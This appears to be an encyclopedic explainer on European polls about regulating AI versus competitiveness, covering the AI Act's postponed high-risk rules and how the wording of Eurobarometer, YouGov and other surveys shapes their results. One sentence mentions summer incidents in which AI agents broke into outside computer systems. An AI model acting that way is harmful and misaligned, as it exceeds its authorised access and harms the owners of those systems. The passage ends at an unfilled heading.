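# European public opinion polls on AI regulation versus competitiveness

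## The dispute over delaying the AI Act, and how polls can measure it

Since 2023 the European Commission, universities, campaign groups and polling companies working for clients have asked Europeans whether they want artificial intelligence regulated, whom they trust with it, and whether rules should come before speed and competitiveness. Some of these surveys are part of Eurobarometer, the EU institutions' own polling programme.

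In 2024 the EU passed a law on AI, the AI Act, and in 2026 it postponed the law's rules for the riskiest uses. Some people wanted the rules to apply on schedule even if this slowed European AI development, a position called "regulation first" here. Others wanted a delay, though not all for the same reason. Both camps have cited public opinion, but whether a poll supports either of them depends on exactly what the EU postponed and how the pollster worded the question.

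### What the AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act regulates AI according to how risky its use is. It bans a few practices, imposes transparency duties on some other systems (AI-generated images, for example, must carry a machine-readable mark) and leaves most AI alone. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those that power chatbots.

The current dispute is mostly about high-risk AI systems, where errors can damage safety, rights or life chances. A system can count as high-risk because it is a safety component in a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or because the Act lists its use. Armangau's *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* gives analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications as examples of listed uses. Companies that sell high-risk systems must manage the risks, keep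 a quality management system, show before the sale that the product meets the requirements, and monitor it afterwards.

How a company shows this depends heavily on harmonised standards, technical documents that turn a legal duty ("manage risk") into concrete steps. The law presumes that a company that follows them has complied. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

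The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts were due to apply in stages. The table lists the original dates and the dates that have applied since the 2026 amendment.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Most remaining rules | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
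| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules, listed uses (hiring, credit, exams) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules, AI built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### How the postponement came about

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the amendment, officially called the Digital Omnibus on AI, or "AI omnibus" for short. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, the Commission initially wanted to tie the high-risk rules to the arrival of standards or other compliance tools rather than set fixed new dates. Once the Commission confirmed that the tools existed, the rules would apply six months later for the listed uses and twelve months later for products, but no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. The Commission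 estimated that the new timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It made no separate impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical.

After months of lobbying from both directions, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the link to standards and made the latest dates fixed. Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act*. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June (Council of the EU, *Timeline*). According to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, the amendment was published on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules for hiring, credit and the other listed uses would have started to apply.

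Saying that "the EU delayed the AI Act" is therefore imprecise. Most of the Act went ahead on 2 August 2026, and the omnibus added bans, starting on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or fake intimate images of real people without their consent. Poll respondents who say that "AI rules" should or should not wait may be thinking of chatbots or deepfakes, whose rules the omnibus left largely on schedule.

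For some systems, the change goes further than the delay of sixteen months (listed uses) or twelve months (products) in the table. Under the final legal text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption also covers new units of the same type and model, so a company that first sells a CV-screening tool in November 2027 can keep selling it unchanged. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a later start date increases the number of other systems that may never have to comply. This effect is hard to fit into a survey question.

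Ståhl and Romani (2026) point out in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that the omnibus removed machinery entirely from the directly applicable high-risk rules. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the EU's machinery law. Ståhl and Romani consider workers who use machines such as AI-equipped forklifts to be in limbo until then.

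The argument has continued despite the new dates. The Commission has planned to follow the omnibus with a wider "fitness check" of all EU digital rules. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, in *EU-kommissionen fortsätter förenklingsarbetet på det digitala området*, interprets the Commission's 2027 work programme as keeping simplification and competitiveness high on the agenda. Meanwhile, the Commission has kept preparing for December 2027, when some users of high-risk systems must start making fundamental rights assessments. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission was collecting comments on a template for these assessments in November.

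There is also pressure for stricter regulation and enforcement, much of it a response to the summer's incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes complaints from the Commission president's own political camp that enforcement is too weak, and cites New York Times reporting that the Commission had not yet decided whether to regulate more strictly.

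### Waiting for standards, or waiting for European firms

People can favour delaying the AI Act for quite different reasons. One is that preparations for applying it are unfinished. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a position paper published in February, the digital industry trade association argued that the standards would not be ready in time, official guidance was still pending, and several member states were still setting up their enforcement authorities. Without these, it said, "compliance is not realistically possible". Parliament and the Council gave much the same reason in the law itself. People can accept this argument without thinking the rules too strict. Someone who wants tough regulation of hiring software could accept a postponement because the rules would not protect anyone until compliance could be checked.

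The other reason for delay is to let Europe catch up. Supporters of this view want to hold back the rules until Europe has competitive AI companies of its own, because they think rules that bind too early will keep those companies from growing. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered the omnibus through Parliament, came close to this argument in the debate before the vote, telling entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" so that Europe could become "an AI continent". Michael McNamara, the other member, defended the same text as a matter of legal certainty that left the Act's structure intact. The 423 members who voted yes did not have to say which reason they agreed with.

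The reasons for delay differ in what would end it. The readiness argument would no longer apply once the standards bodies had published all their standards and companies had had time to adapt. The argument about catching up would still apply, because it depends on the state of European industry, and the omnibus contains no test for that.

In practice, the two arguments appear together. DIGITALEUROPE also wants lasting cuts to the Act's obligations, and it opens its case by citing Europe's technological competitiveness. The readiness argument may well return before December 2027. The association says companies typically need at least twelve months to build a finished standard into their products. By that estimate, any standard for the listed uses that appears after 2 December 2026 will be late. By October, only one had appeared.

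Opposition to the delay is mixed as well. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time", but thinks the Act overregulates and wanted deeper changes. A poll that counted everyone dissatisfied with the postponement as "regulation first" would misclassify Raposo.

### Three ways of asking

Suppose a pollster wants to know what Europeans think of the rules for AI that screens job applicants. The examples and figures that follow are invented.

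A **single-item question** asks about one goal on its own, such as "How important is it to you that the EU has strict rules for AI that screens job applicants?" Later in the interview, the pollster may ask, "How important is it to you that European companies can develop such AI quickly?" A respondent can call both very important, and most people probably will, because both goals are desirable and respondents don't have to choose between them.

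If 80% of respondents call strict rules important and 75% call speed important, at least 55% must have said yes to both, because the figures add up to 155%. At that minimum, 25% care only about the rules, 20% care only about speed, and 55% want both. If the two goals conflict, the first two groups will presumably stick to their preference, but the survey doesn't show which goal the 55% would choose. Support for the rules could be anywhere from 25%, if they all side with speed, to 80%, if they all side with the rules. Campaigners on either side can still accurately cite a large majority, either the 80% who call strict rules important or the 75% who call speed important.

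A **forced-choice question** makes respondents pick between two options: "Which comes closer to your view? (A) The EU should apply its rules for hiring AI on schedule, even if European companies fall behind. (B) The EU should postpone these rules until European companies have caught up, even if some applicants suffer unfair decisions in the meantime." The best-known example in the AI debate is a YouGov poll in seven countries. The answers show respondents' priorities, but only for the conflict as the pollster described it. If the pollster deletes the clause about unfair decisions, option B will probably gain support. Some respondents may also reject the premise that the rules hold companies back. Niestadt cites researchers who argue that the Act sets "guardrails, not barriers" and could make companies more confident to innovate, and neither option fits a respondent who agrees with them.

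This example also tests only one reason for delay, because option B is about letting European companies catch up. A pollster interested in readiness would have to write something like "The EU should postpone these rules until the technical standards that companies need are ready". The same person could reject option B and accept this statement, so a majority against waiting for European companies does not show that most people oppose waiting for standards.

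In a **conjoint experiment** respondents see two policy packages side by side and choose one, usually several times over. A computer fills in the features at random, so that one screen might look like this:

| | Package 1 | Package 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for hiring AI start | On schedule | Two years later |
| Who checks the software | The company that makes it | An independent body |
| European AI companies | Keep pace with US rivals | Fall further behind |

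Because the features vary independently, the researcher can take all the packages with an on-schedule start and see how often people chose them. If people chose those packages 54% of the time and packages with a later start 46% of the time, the start date shifted the choice by 8 percentage points. If keeping pace with US rivals shifted it by 12 points, that feature mattered more. Respondents never have to say whether they prefer safety or growth, so it is harder for them to give the answer that sounds best. The results apply only to the options shown, and a ten-year delay might have shifted the choice by far more than 8 points. They are also averages, so 8 points can mean a mild preference among many people or a strong one among a few.

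Whatever the type of question, a percentage's reliability also depends on **sampling error**, the chance difference between the people a pollster interviewed and the whole population. For a random sample of 1,000 people and a result near 50%, the result will be within about 3 points of the population's figure in 95 samples out of 100. This margin does not include errors from bad wording or from groups the pollster failed to reach.

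**"Don't know" shares** are the percentages of people who gave no opinion, and they can be large on a subject this technical. If 45% are in favor, 35% are against and 20% are undecided, the result becomes 56% to 44% when the pollster leaves out the undecided. In a 2026 Eurobarometer, the split was 80% to 15%, so leaving out the undecided would change the result much less.

Whoever pays for a poll can choose its subject, influence its wording and decide which results to publish. This is a good reason to read the full questionnaire before the press release, although it does not make the answers false.

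## Eurobarometer surveys on AI rules and trust

Every year since 2023, the European Commission has run a Eurobarometer on the Digital Decade, the EU's programme of technology targets for 2030. These surveys contain the EU's main polling on AI rules, but the questions have changed too much for the results to form a trend.

The survey design stayed largely the same from 2023 to 2025. In most countries, interviewers visited randomly chosen addresses and questioned one person aged 15 or over in each household. In a few, they interviewed some or all respondents by video. They did not reveal beforehand that the Commission was the client. The 2025 survey had 26,319 respondents, an average of 975 per member state, and the polling company weighted the answers by each country's population. The sampling error for an EU-wide figure near 50% is roughly a little over one percentage point, so a change of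 a point or two between years is weak evidence that opinion has shifted.

### Importance ratings, 2023 to 2025

The 2023 survey, no. 532, hardly touched on AI. According to the European Commission's *The Digital Decade* (2023), interviewers asked how important cooperation between member states was for each of four actions. Of the respondents, 86% called cooperation important for ensuring that digital technologies "respect fundamental rights and European values", and 82% called it important for ensuring that European companies "can grow to shape our digital environment and compete globally". Each action had its own question, so respondents could approve of both without having to choose between them.

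Another question in the same survey listed eleven things that people's own country could do by 2030 and let them pick only two. Protecting users from cyber attacks came first with 30%, followed by high-speed internet for everyone (27%) and protection from disinformation and illegal content (26%). Helping businesses to digitalise got 10%, and supporting innovative start-ups came last with 8%. These results are only loosely comparable with the 82%, because supporting start-ups at home is not the same as helping European companies compete globally, and regulating AI was not on the list. Still, they suggest that people can call business growth important and give it low priority. The 2025 questionnaire had no question of this kind.

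Survey no. 551 was the first to include a question on AI itself. The European Commission's *The Digital Decade* (2024) reports that 78% thought it important for public authorities to shape the development of AI and other digital technologies so that they respect "our rights and values", and 82% thought it important for authorities to help European companies become "European Champions". The 2023 figure on rights was 86%, but that question was about cooperation between governments on digital technology in general rather than what authorities should do about AI, so the fall does not show that people had come to care less about rights.

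The 2025 survey (no. 566) repeated both items with small changes to the questionnaire. The European Commission's *The Digital Decade 2025* (2025) reports 83% for shaping AI and 85% for European Champions.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Respect for rights and values | European companies competing globally |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 532 | 2–26 March 2023 | 86% (digital technologies) | 82% |
| No. 551 | 6 March–8 April 2024 | 78% (AI and other digital technologies) | 82% |
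| No. 566 | 18 February–16 March 2025 | 83% (AI and new digital technologies) | 85% |

At least 68% of respondents must have called both goals important (83 + 85 − 100). In Ireland, where each item got 93%, the overlap was at least 86%. The survey had no question about which goal respondents would give up, so the slightly higher figure for competitiveness (85% against 83%) does not show that Europeans put it first.

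Strength of feeling doesn't separate the goals either. Across the EU, 41% called shaping AI "very important" and 40% said this of European Champions.

The two-point gap comes mainly from older people. Among those under 25, 89% called shaping AI important and 88% said the same of European Champions. Among those aged 55 and over, the figures were 76% and 80%. The gap was wider among people who never use the internet, at 49% and 59%, and about a quarter of them had no opinion on the AI item. Some of the apparent preference for companies may therefore reflect unfamiliarity with AI.

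The AI item is also vague about what authorities should do. They can "shape" a technology by passing laws, funding research or choosing what to buy for schools and hospitals, so a respondent who thinks the AI Act is too strict could still call this important. The fieldwork ended eight months before the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, so the 83% can't measure opinion on postponing the high-risk rules.

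### Two headlines from one survey on AI at work

In February 2025 the Commission published Special Eurobarometer 554, a survey on AI in the workplace. Of the respondents, 62% were positive about robots and AI at work, and 84% wanted such technology to be carefully managed. The Commission's headline was about support for AI at work, while CEPIS, a European association of IT professionals' societies, presented the same survey as a call for regulation.

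The two headlines mostly describe the same people. At least 46% of respondents must have given both answers (62 + 84 − 100), which is about three quarters of those who were positive about AI at work. The Commission's headline left out a condition that most of these supporters attached. The CEPIS headline does not follow directly from the answers, since careful management does not have to mean a law. Even without the AI Act, a company can manage its scheduling software carefully by checking it for errors and telling staff how it works.

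*Artificial intelligence in Europe*, published on the EU's open data portal, data.europa.eu, reports that more than 70% of Eurobarometer respondents thought that AI and robots improve productivity at work. Sixty-six per cent thought that AI could destroy more jobs than it creates, so at least a third must have believed both. When asked whether AI helps to make accurate decisions at work, 53% said yes and 38% were sceptical. This question is close to the concern behind the high-risk rules for hiring software, and opinion on it was much more divided than on the need for careful management.

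### The 2026 choice: careful regulation or few restrictions

In February and March 2026, while the omnibus was before Parliament and the Council, interviewers for survey no. 572 finally asked respondents about a trade-off. The Commission released the main AI result early and published the full survey on 17 June, the day after Parliament approved the omnibus.

The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026) quotes the two statements. The statement that AI development "should be carefully regulated to ensure safety", at the cost of "some constraints" for the developers, got 80%. The statement that it should go ahead with "as few restrictions as possible", at the cost of "some safety risks", got 15%. The newspaper writes of people agreeing with the statements, but the shares add up to 95%, as one would expect if each respondent picked one and a few had no opinion.

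This is better evidence than the earlier ratings, because people who chose regulation had to accept a cost. But the costs were uneven.

| | Careful regulation | Few restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit named | Safety | None |
| Cost named | "Some constraints" | "Some safety risks" |
| Who bears the cost | AI developers | Not stated, so possibly the respondent |
| Share | 80% | 15% |

Most respondents are not AI developers, so the burden of regulation would fall on others, but having few restrictions could harm them or their children. The question also gives no reason to want fewer restrictions, such as the benefits supporters of lighter rules usually have in mind: cheaper services, better medical tools, jobs, or European companies catching up with American ones. Finally, "carefully" sounds moderate and "as few restrictions as possible" sounds extreme, so a person who wanted somewhat lighter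 rules than the AI Act would probably have picked careful regulation as the closer option.

A more balanced version of the question might have asked people to choose between regulation "even if useful AI products reach Europe later" and fewer restrictions "to help European companies grow, even if this means some safety risks". Support for regulation would probably have been lower, though how much lower is a guess. To move the result from 80–15 to 47–48, 33 people in every 100 would have had to change sides. The result shows that few Europeans want AI to be nearly unregulated, but not how many want the high-risk rules to start in August 2026 rather than December 2027, since both dates are compatible with careful regulation.

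Some reports of the results changed the wording of the survey statement. The European Commission's early release, *Children’s protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026), stayed close to the original and kept the word "constraints". But the Commission's report to Parliament and the Council, *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026), says that around four in five Europeans want AI carefully regulated "even if this slows down developers". Respondents had not agreed to a slowdown. A constraint such as a duty to keep records need not delay a product, and the dispute over the omnibus is largely about speed. The Commission's web page presenting the results, *2026 State of the Digital Decade package* (2026), says that 80% support careful regulation, without mentioning constraints or delays. *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* (2026),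 from the health technology site HTN, describes the 15% as favouring development "without restrictions", which is more radical than "as few restrictions as possible".

### Support for European AI in the same survey

Most people who chose careful regulation also wanted to support European industry. HTN reports that 74% of respondents in the same survey thought supporting EU companies to develop European-owned AI tools should be a priority, so at least 54% must have wanted both. Politicians therefore have majority support for helping European AI companies and for strict rules, as long as the two don't conflict.

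The Brussels Times reports that 66% of Belgians wanted the EU and its member states to work on speeding up the development and adoption of AI, and 80% chose careful regulation. At least 46% of Belgians must therefore have supported both. They may have seen no conflict between the two, or they may have thought that faster progress should come from money and computing power rather than looser laws. More Belgians wanted the EU to work with member states on cybersecurity and protection from online threats (93%) than on speeding up AI (66%).

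Support for European technology also looks weaker when people are asked about paying more for it. According to the European Commission, 85% wanted the EU to prioritise investment in digital services developed and controlled in Europe, and 82% wanted it to depend less on technology from outside, but 58% were willing to switch to an EU-based provider themselves at slightly higher cost. People may reasonably want governments to invest without wanting to pay more for their own email. Still, a drop of more than 20 points for a slightly higher price is a reason for caution about the other large majorities in these surveys, because most come from questions that mention no price.

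The survey also asked what would encourage people to switch. The top three answers were greater security and reliability (50%), better protection of personal data (49%), and clearer rules and consumer protection (39%), according to the Commission's press release, reproduced in Europalov's *Digital Decade* (2026). Supporting the EU economy and competitiveness came fifth with 30%. For many people, good protection is part of the appeal of a European product. This fits the argument that strict rules can be a selling point for European companies, although people may not act on their survey answers, and the question was about digital services in general rather than AI specifically.

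### Trust in the EU's protection of digital rights

People who want regulation do not necessarily trust the regulator. The Digital Decade surveys ask people how well "the EU protects your rights in the digital environment". In 2023, 50% answered "very well" or "fairly well" and 36% "not very well" or "not at all well". The split was 45% to 44% in 2024 and 44% to 41% in 2025. In 2026 the positive share rose to 51%.

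HTN reports that confidence in the EU has risen "significantly" since 2025. The seven-point rise is too large to be sampling error, but it only brings the figure back to where it was in 2023.

Results differ more between countries than between years. In 2023, according to the European Commission, 69% of people in Ireland thought that the EU protected their digital rights well, compared with 39% in France and 32% in Greece. Across the EU, 11% answered "don't know", compared with 21% in Bulgaria.

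It is hard to say what these figures imply for the AI Act. The question covers everything from stolen passwords to social media, and the early 2023 respondents answered before the Act existed. People who think the EU protects them badly might want tougher rules or might have concluded that EU rules don't work, while those who think it protects them well might want to keep the current rules or might feel safe enough to accept a delay. The rise in 2026 can't be a response to the final omnibus either, because Parliament and the Council adopted it only after the fieldwork ended.

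### Does the wording favour the Commission?

The Commission pays for these surveys and also writes the policies they cover, and some scholars have long thought that this affects the questions. Höpner and Jurczyk checked Eurobarometers from 1995 to 2010 against ten rules of good opinion research in their 2015 discussion paper, *How the Eurobarometer Blurs the Line between Research and Propaganda*. They found hypothetical and leading questions, questions on matters that respondents could hardly know about, unbalanced answer options, and earlier passages in the interview that influenced later answers. They also accuse the programme of dropping questions that had produced critical answers. In their view, the flaws consistently made the public look more favourable to European integration, and this was very unlikely to be an accident.

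The pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann had already made this complaint in 1993, when she criticised Eurobarometer's "sunshine questions", which can reveal only the positive side of public opinion. Höpner and Jurczyk (2012) cite her in the German article on which the discussion paper is based.

Defenders of Eurobarometer answer that it uses scientific methods and supplies much of the data that researchers use to study European integration. But according to Nissen's *Beobachtung oder Intervention* ("observation or intervention"), its founder, Jacques-René Rabier, wanted from the early 1960s both to find out what Europeans thought about Europe and to make it known. Those are legitimate aims for a public body, but they give the sponsor an interest in results worth publicising.

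The defence of the methods is convincing about the sample. Random selection and interviewers who don't name their client remove possible sources of bias, but neither helps if the question is slanted, which was Höpner and Jurczyk's concern. Their examples end in 2010, so the recent surveys need to be judged on their own questionnaires.

Some of the earlier problems remain in the 2025 survey. Before asking for importance ratings, interviewers read out a text about the Digital Decade. It described commitments to better infrastructure, digital skills and fast internet for everyone, but included no costs or objections. The AI item that followed combined AI with "new digital technologies", and rights with values, so it is unclear what people were endorsing. Most items in the list are sunshine questions in Noelle-Neumann's sense, because it is hard to oppose technology that respects "our rights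 and values".

The trust question has a similar problem. Shortly before asking how well the EU protects digital rights, interviewers told respondents that many rights "are protected in the European Union" and also apply online. This probably raises the share of positive answers, but it doesn't explain the fall between 2023 and 2025, since interviewers read almost the same text in both years.

Other parts of the questionnaires are less open to criticism. The importance ratings offered a balanced choice of two positive and two negative answers. The Commission also kept asking the trust question after the positive share had fallen from 50% to 45% and then to 44%, and it published each result. Höpner and Jurczyk accused it of doing the opposite with questions that produced critical answers.

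It is unclear which answer to the 2026 question on AI would have suited the sponsor. A large majority for careful regulation makes the AI Act, which the Commission proposed, look popular, but it is awkward for the Commission because it also proposed postponing the Act's high-risk rules. The older criticism applies better to the questions about European-owned AI and less dependence on foreign technology, because these questions invite people to approve of more EU action and nearly all of them leave out what it would cost.

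## Polls that made Europeans choose between regulation and faster AI development

The 2026 Eurobarometer asked people to accept "some constraints" on AI developers in return for safety. Three surveys from late 2025 came closer to the dispute over the omnibus because they set faster AI development or European competitiveness against other goals. In all three, more respondents favored the other goals. But those goals differed between surveys, and only one survey presented slower AI development as a consequence of regulation.

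### YouGov's seven-country poll

In autumn 2025 the polling company YouGov surveyed adults in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain. It asked which of two statements came closest to their view:

| | Regulation first | Free development first |
|---|---|---|
| "It is more important that..." | "governments put effective regulations in place" | "new technology such as AI can be developed freely" |
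| "even if..." | "this slows down the development of AI" | "this means that the industry is less regulated" |

Majorities of 55% to 73% in every country chose regulation, while 11% to 20% chose free development. YouGov's *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2025) contain the full German figures, from 1,001 people surveyed between 23 September and 1 October. YouGov surveyed 1,033 Romanians on the same dates. The Spanish figures come from a later YouGov research paper by English, Posthofen and colleagues.

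| Country | Regulation first | Free development first | Don't know | Regulation first, among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 73% | 16% | 11% | 82% |
| Germany | 59% | 19% | 22% | 76% |
| Romania | 55% | 20% | 26% | 73% |

Spain had the largest majority for regulation and Romania the smallest. They are 18 points apart overall but only 9 points apart among people who chose a side, so much of the gap comes from undecided people. The undecided could not have overturned the result. If every undecided German had picked free development, regulation would still have led by 59% to 41%.

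In Germany, regulation also led among the voters of all four parties that YouGov reported separately. The margin was 76% to 14% among Green voters, 60% to 24% among those of the centre-right CDU/CSU, and 52% to 18% among those of the far-right AfD. It was narrowest among people aged 25 to 34, at 48% to 29%, but that group had only 123 respondents. The preference is similar in the United States, the country Europe wants to catch up with, where English and colleagues report that 71% of Americans put regulation first.

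### What "effective" and "slows down" leave open

The word "effective" gives the first statement an advantage, since hardly anyone wants ineffective rules. People with almost any opinion of the AI Act could choose that statement, whether they think the Act is too weak, think it is about right, or want less paperwork and simpler rules that work. Even a supporter of the omnibus could choose it, because the readiness argument is that the high-risk rules can't work properly until the standards exist.

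*Europeans are embracing AI, but still want tighter regulations*, a Euronews report by Pereira and Yilmaz, first quotes the result correctly but then describes Spain as the country most in favour of "greater" regulation. The question used neither "tighter" nor "greater". YouGov's own researchers, English and colleagues, also go beyond the question's wording when they conclude that people want "more regulation of tech, AI, and social media, not less". They also describe the EU as still "crafting" its AI legislation, although the AI Act had been law since 2024.

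YouGov didn't ask whether the AI rules were too strict or too lax, though it asked this about social media rules in the same questionnaire. In Germany, 42% called the EU's social media rules too relaxed, 25% about right and 7% too tight. In Romania the figures were 27%, 27% and 18%. A majority of Romanians supported regulating AI, but only about a quarter wanted stricter rules for social media. The technologies differ, but the Romanian answers suggest that people can support regulation without wanting more of it.

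The slowdown in the first statement is just as vague. It could last three months or ten years, and it could affect AI everywhere or only in Europe. The argument for letting European firms catch up depends on where it applies, because only a purely European slowdown would put them further behind. Like the 2026 Eurobarometer question, YouGov's leaves out the benefits that people might lose.

Some respondents may welcome a slowdown because they dislike AI. In Germany, 42% thought that AI had a negative impact on society, while 37% thought its impact was positive. But dislike of AI can't fully explain support for regulation, because Spaniards were the most optimistic of the seven publics, with 50% seeing a positive impact on society, and were also the most likely to put regulation first.

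### Do Europeans know that Europe is behind?

YouGov also asked how European technology companies compared with American and Chinese ones. In every country, the most common answer was that they were competitive with American companies. That share was highest in Spain and the Netherlands, at 43% in both.

| How European tech companies compare | Superior | Competitive | Inferior | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
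| Germany: with US companies | 7% | 41% | 29% | 23% |
| Germany: with Chinese companies | 6% | 26% | 45% | 23% |
| Romania: with US companies | 12% | 33% | 27% | 28% |
| Romania: with Chinese companies | 12% | 24% | 38% | 26% |

The German figures offer at best weak support for the idea that people chose regulation because they underestimate how far behind Europe is. Someone who wants to delay the rules so that European firms can catch up could argue this, and if it is true, people who do see a gap should be keener on free development. Men were more likely than women to call European firms inferior to American ones (37% against 21%) and to choose free development (24% against 13%). But AfD voters were the most likely of the four parties' voters to see European firms as inferior (36%), and only 18% of them chose free development, about the same as Germans in general. YouGov's tables break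 down answers to the regulation question by age, sex, region and past vote, but not by whether people saw a gap, so the argument remains possible but unproven.

The regulation-first side would also be overstating the evidence if it argued that Europeans see no emergency that would justify holding back the rules. "Competitive" was the most common answer but not a majority, and even with those who called European companies superior added, the share was only 48% in Germany and 45% in Romania. Many Europeans also think their companies trail China's.

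The question covered technology companies in general, so respondents may have been thinking of business software or music streaming. In Euronews, Pereira and Yilmaz nevertheless present the answers as being about AI. They also report that 50% of Spaniards and 48% of Romanians expect AI to help economic growth, but those are YouGov's figures for AI's impact on society. The figures for growth were 39% and 36%.

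### IE University: competitiveness against security, inclusion and hospitals

*European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), an annual technology survey by Spain's IE University, polled 3,010 adults in nine EU countries and the UK in October of that year. With about 300 people per country, the sampling error for a national figure near 50% is almost 6 points, so only large differences between countries are informative.

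In one question, respondents chose the most important goal for Europe's technological future. Being secure got 42%, being inclusive 36% and being competitive 22%. Competitiveness did not get above 28% in any country.

The option that 42% chose was a Europe that is "safe and resilient in the face of geopolitical threats", which is closer to defence policy than to AI safety rules. People who chose it might want Europe to develop AI faster. In the same survey, 61% approved of using EU funds for civilian technologies such as AI even when these have military applications. The competitiveness option described a Europe that "leads globally", so a person who only wanted Europe to stop falling behind might have passed it over. Few people put technological leadership first, which is a problem for politicians who treat it as the public's main concern. The answers do not show what people would give up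 for that leadership, or whether they want the AI Act's rules on schedule.

A second question asked whether Europe should invest more in AI "to stay competitive" or keep public spending focused on priorities such as education or healthcare. Overall, 71% chose the other priorities and 29% chose AI, with support for AI ranging from 21% in France to 40% in Germany. The question poses a real trade-off, but about public spending rather than regulation. Someone can oppose taking money from hospitals for AI and still want lighter rules, which may seem a cheaper way to help companies. The 71% is therefore better evidence that respondents oppose AI subsidies than that they would accept slower AI development.

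Europeans also tend to put education and healthcare ahead of other priorities, though sometimes by a narrow margin. When IE University asked about raising defence spending at the expense of welfare and social budgets, 47% were in favour and 53% were opposed. Its report highlights the 47% as a sign of growing support, whereas *European Tech Insights* (2025), the survey's web page, leads with the 53%. Measures to improve competitiveness can still win a majority. For example, 56% supported faster visas for foreign scientists and tech experts.

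The published results show no "don't know" answer for any of these questions. In YouGov's polling, 22% of German respondents and 26% of Romanian respondents were undecided about regulation, so some of IE University's respondents may have picked an answer without having much of an opinion.

The survey's question on labelling came closest to an actual AI Act duty. In response, 86% said that apps, videos or ads should clearly state when a voice or image had been created with AI. The question included no downside, but it did describe a specific rule.

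IE University's *68% of Europeans (EU & UK) want government restrictions on AI*, published in October 2023, reported on an earlier edition of the survey. It found that 68% of respondents from the EU and the UK wanted such restrictions "to protect jobs", and that 44% trusted the EU more than their own country to regulate AI. The announcement doesn't give the number of respondents or the exact question behind the 68% figure. The AI Act regulates software that hires or manages workers, but it does not stop companies from replacing workers with AI. Some of the 68% might therefore want something the Act doesn't provide, whenever it takes effect.

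### Safety against innovation: the conjoint experiment

In December 2025, after the Commission had proposed the omnibus, the Swedish political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 members of online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Germany, with 2,010 respondents, was the only EU country. They report the results in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

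Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI: three pairs for the workplace, three for policing and three for warfare. Before each set, they read a short text on the benefits and risks. The proposals had three features, which a computer set at random. One pair looked like this:

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the regulation is to strengthen | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
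| Who develops it | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where it applies | National level | International level |

Respondents chose the proposal they preferred and then rated both from 1 to 7. Other pairs combined the features differently, for example by having firms write the safety rules, so the researchers could distinguish a wish for safety from distrust of technology firms.

Across the seven countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. They preferred governments over firms by only about 3 points. In Germany the gap between safety and innovation was 21 points, close to the UK's 22 and far above India's 3. China's gap of 1 point was too small to distinguish from chance.

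The 21-point gap in Germany means that people chose safety proposals about 60% of the time and innovation proposals about 40%. These figures understate the preference for safety over innovation, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose, which pulls both figures towards 50%. When one proposal aimed at safety and the other at innovation, Germans must have picked safety roughly 68% of the time. That is somewhat below the 76% for regulation among Germans who chose a side in YouGov's poll, but both surveys found a preference for safety or regulation despite their very different designs.

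The ratings suggest a milder preference. Safety proposals scored only about 0.2 points higher on the seven-point scale, and even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint. Many people seem to have liked both kinds of proposal and leaned towards safety when they had to choose. Careless answering does not explain the result. Only 60% of the Germans passed a demanding attention check, but across the seven countries the preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

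The experiment's main limitation for the dispute over the AI Act is that both options were forms of regulation. Respondents could not choose fewer or later rules, and the innovation proposals did not mention any loss of safety. The experiment therefore measures what people want regulation to achieve. A supporter of the omnibus could accept that safety should come first and still argue for delaying the high-risk rules by sixteen months.

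Lundgren and Tallberg also compared "elite" respondents, who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, with people who had none of these. The elite group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker. If the same is true in Europe, officials and executives who judge public opinion by the people around them will underestimate how much others care about safety. But the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and it pools all seven countries. High earners and graduates made up a much larger share of the sample in India than in Germany, and Indians overall had a weak preference for safety, so differences between countries may explain part of the gap. The elite group also showed more support for government authority over technology firms, so its weaker preference for safety does not suggest a general dislike of regulation.

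### How firm these opinions are

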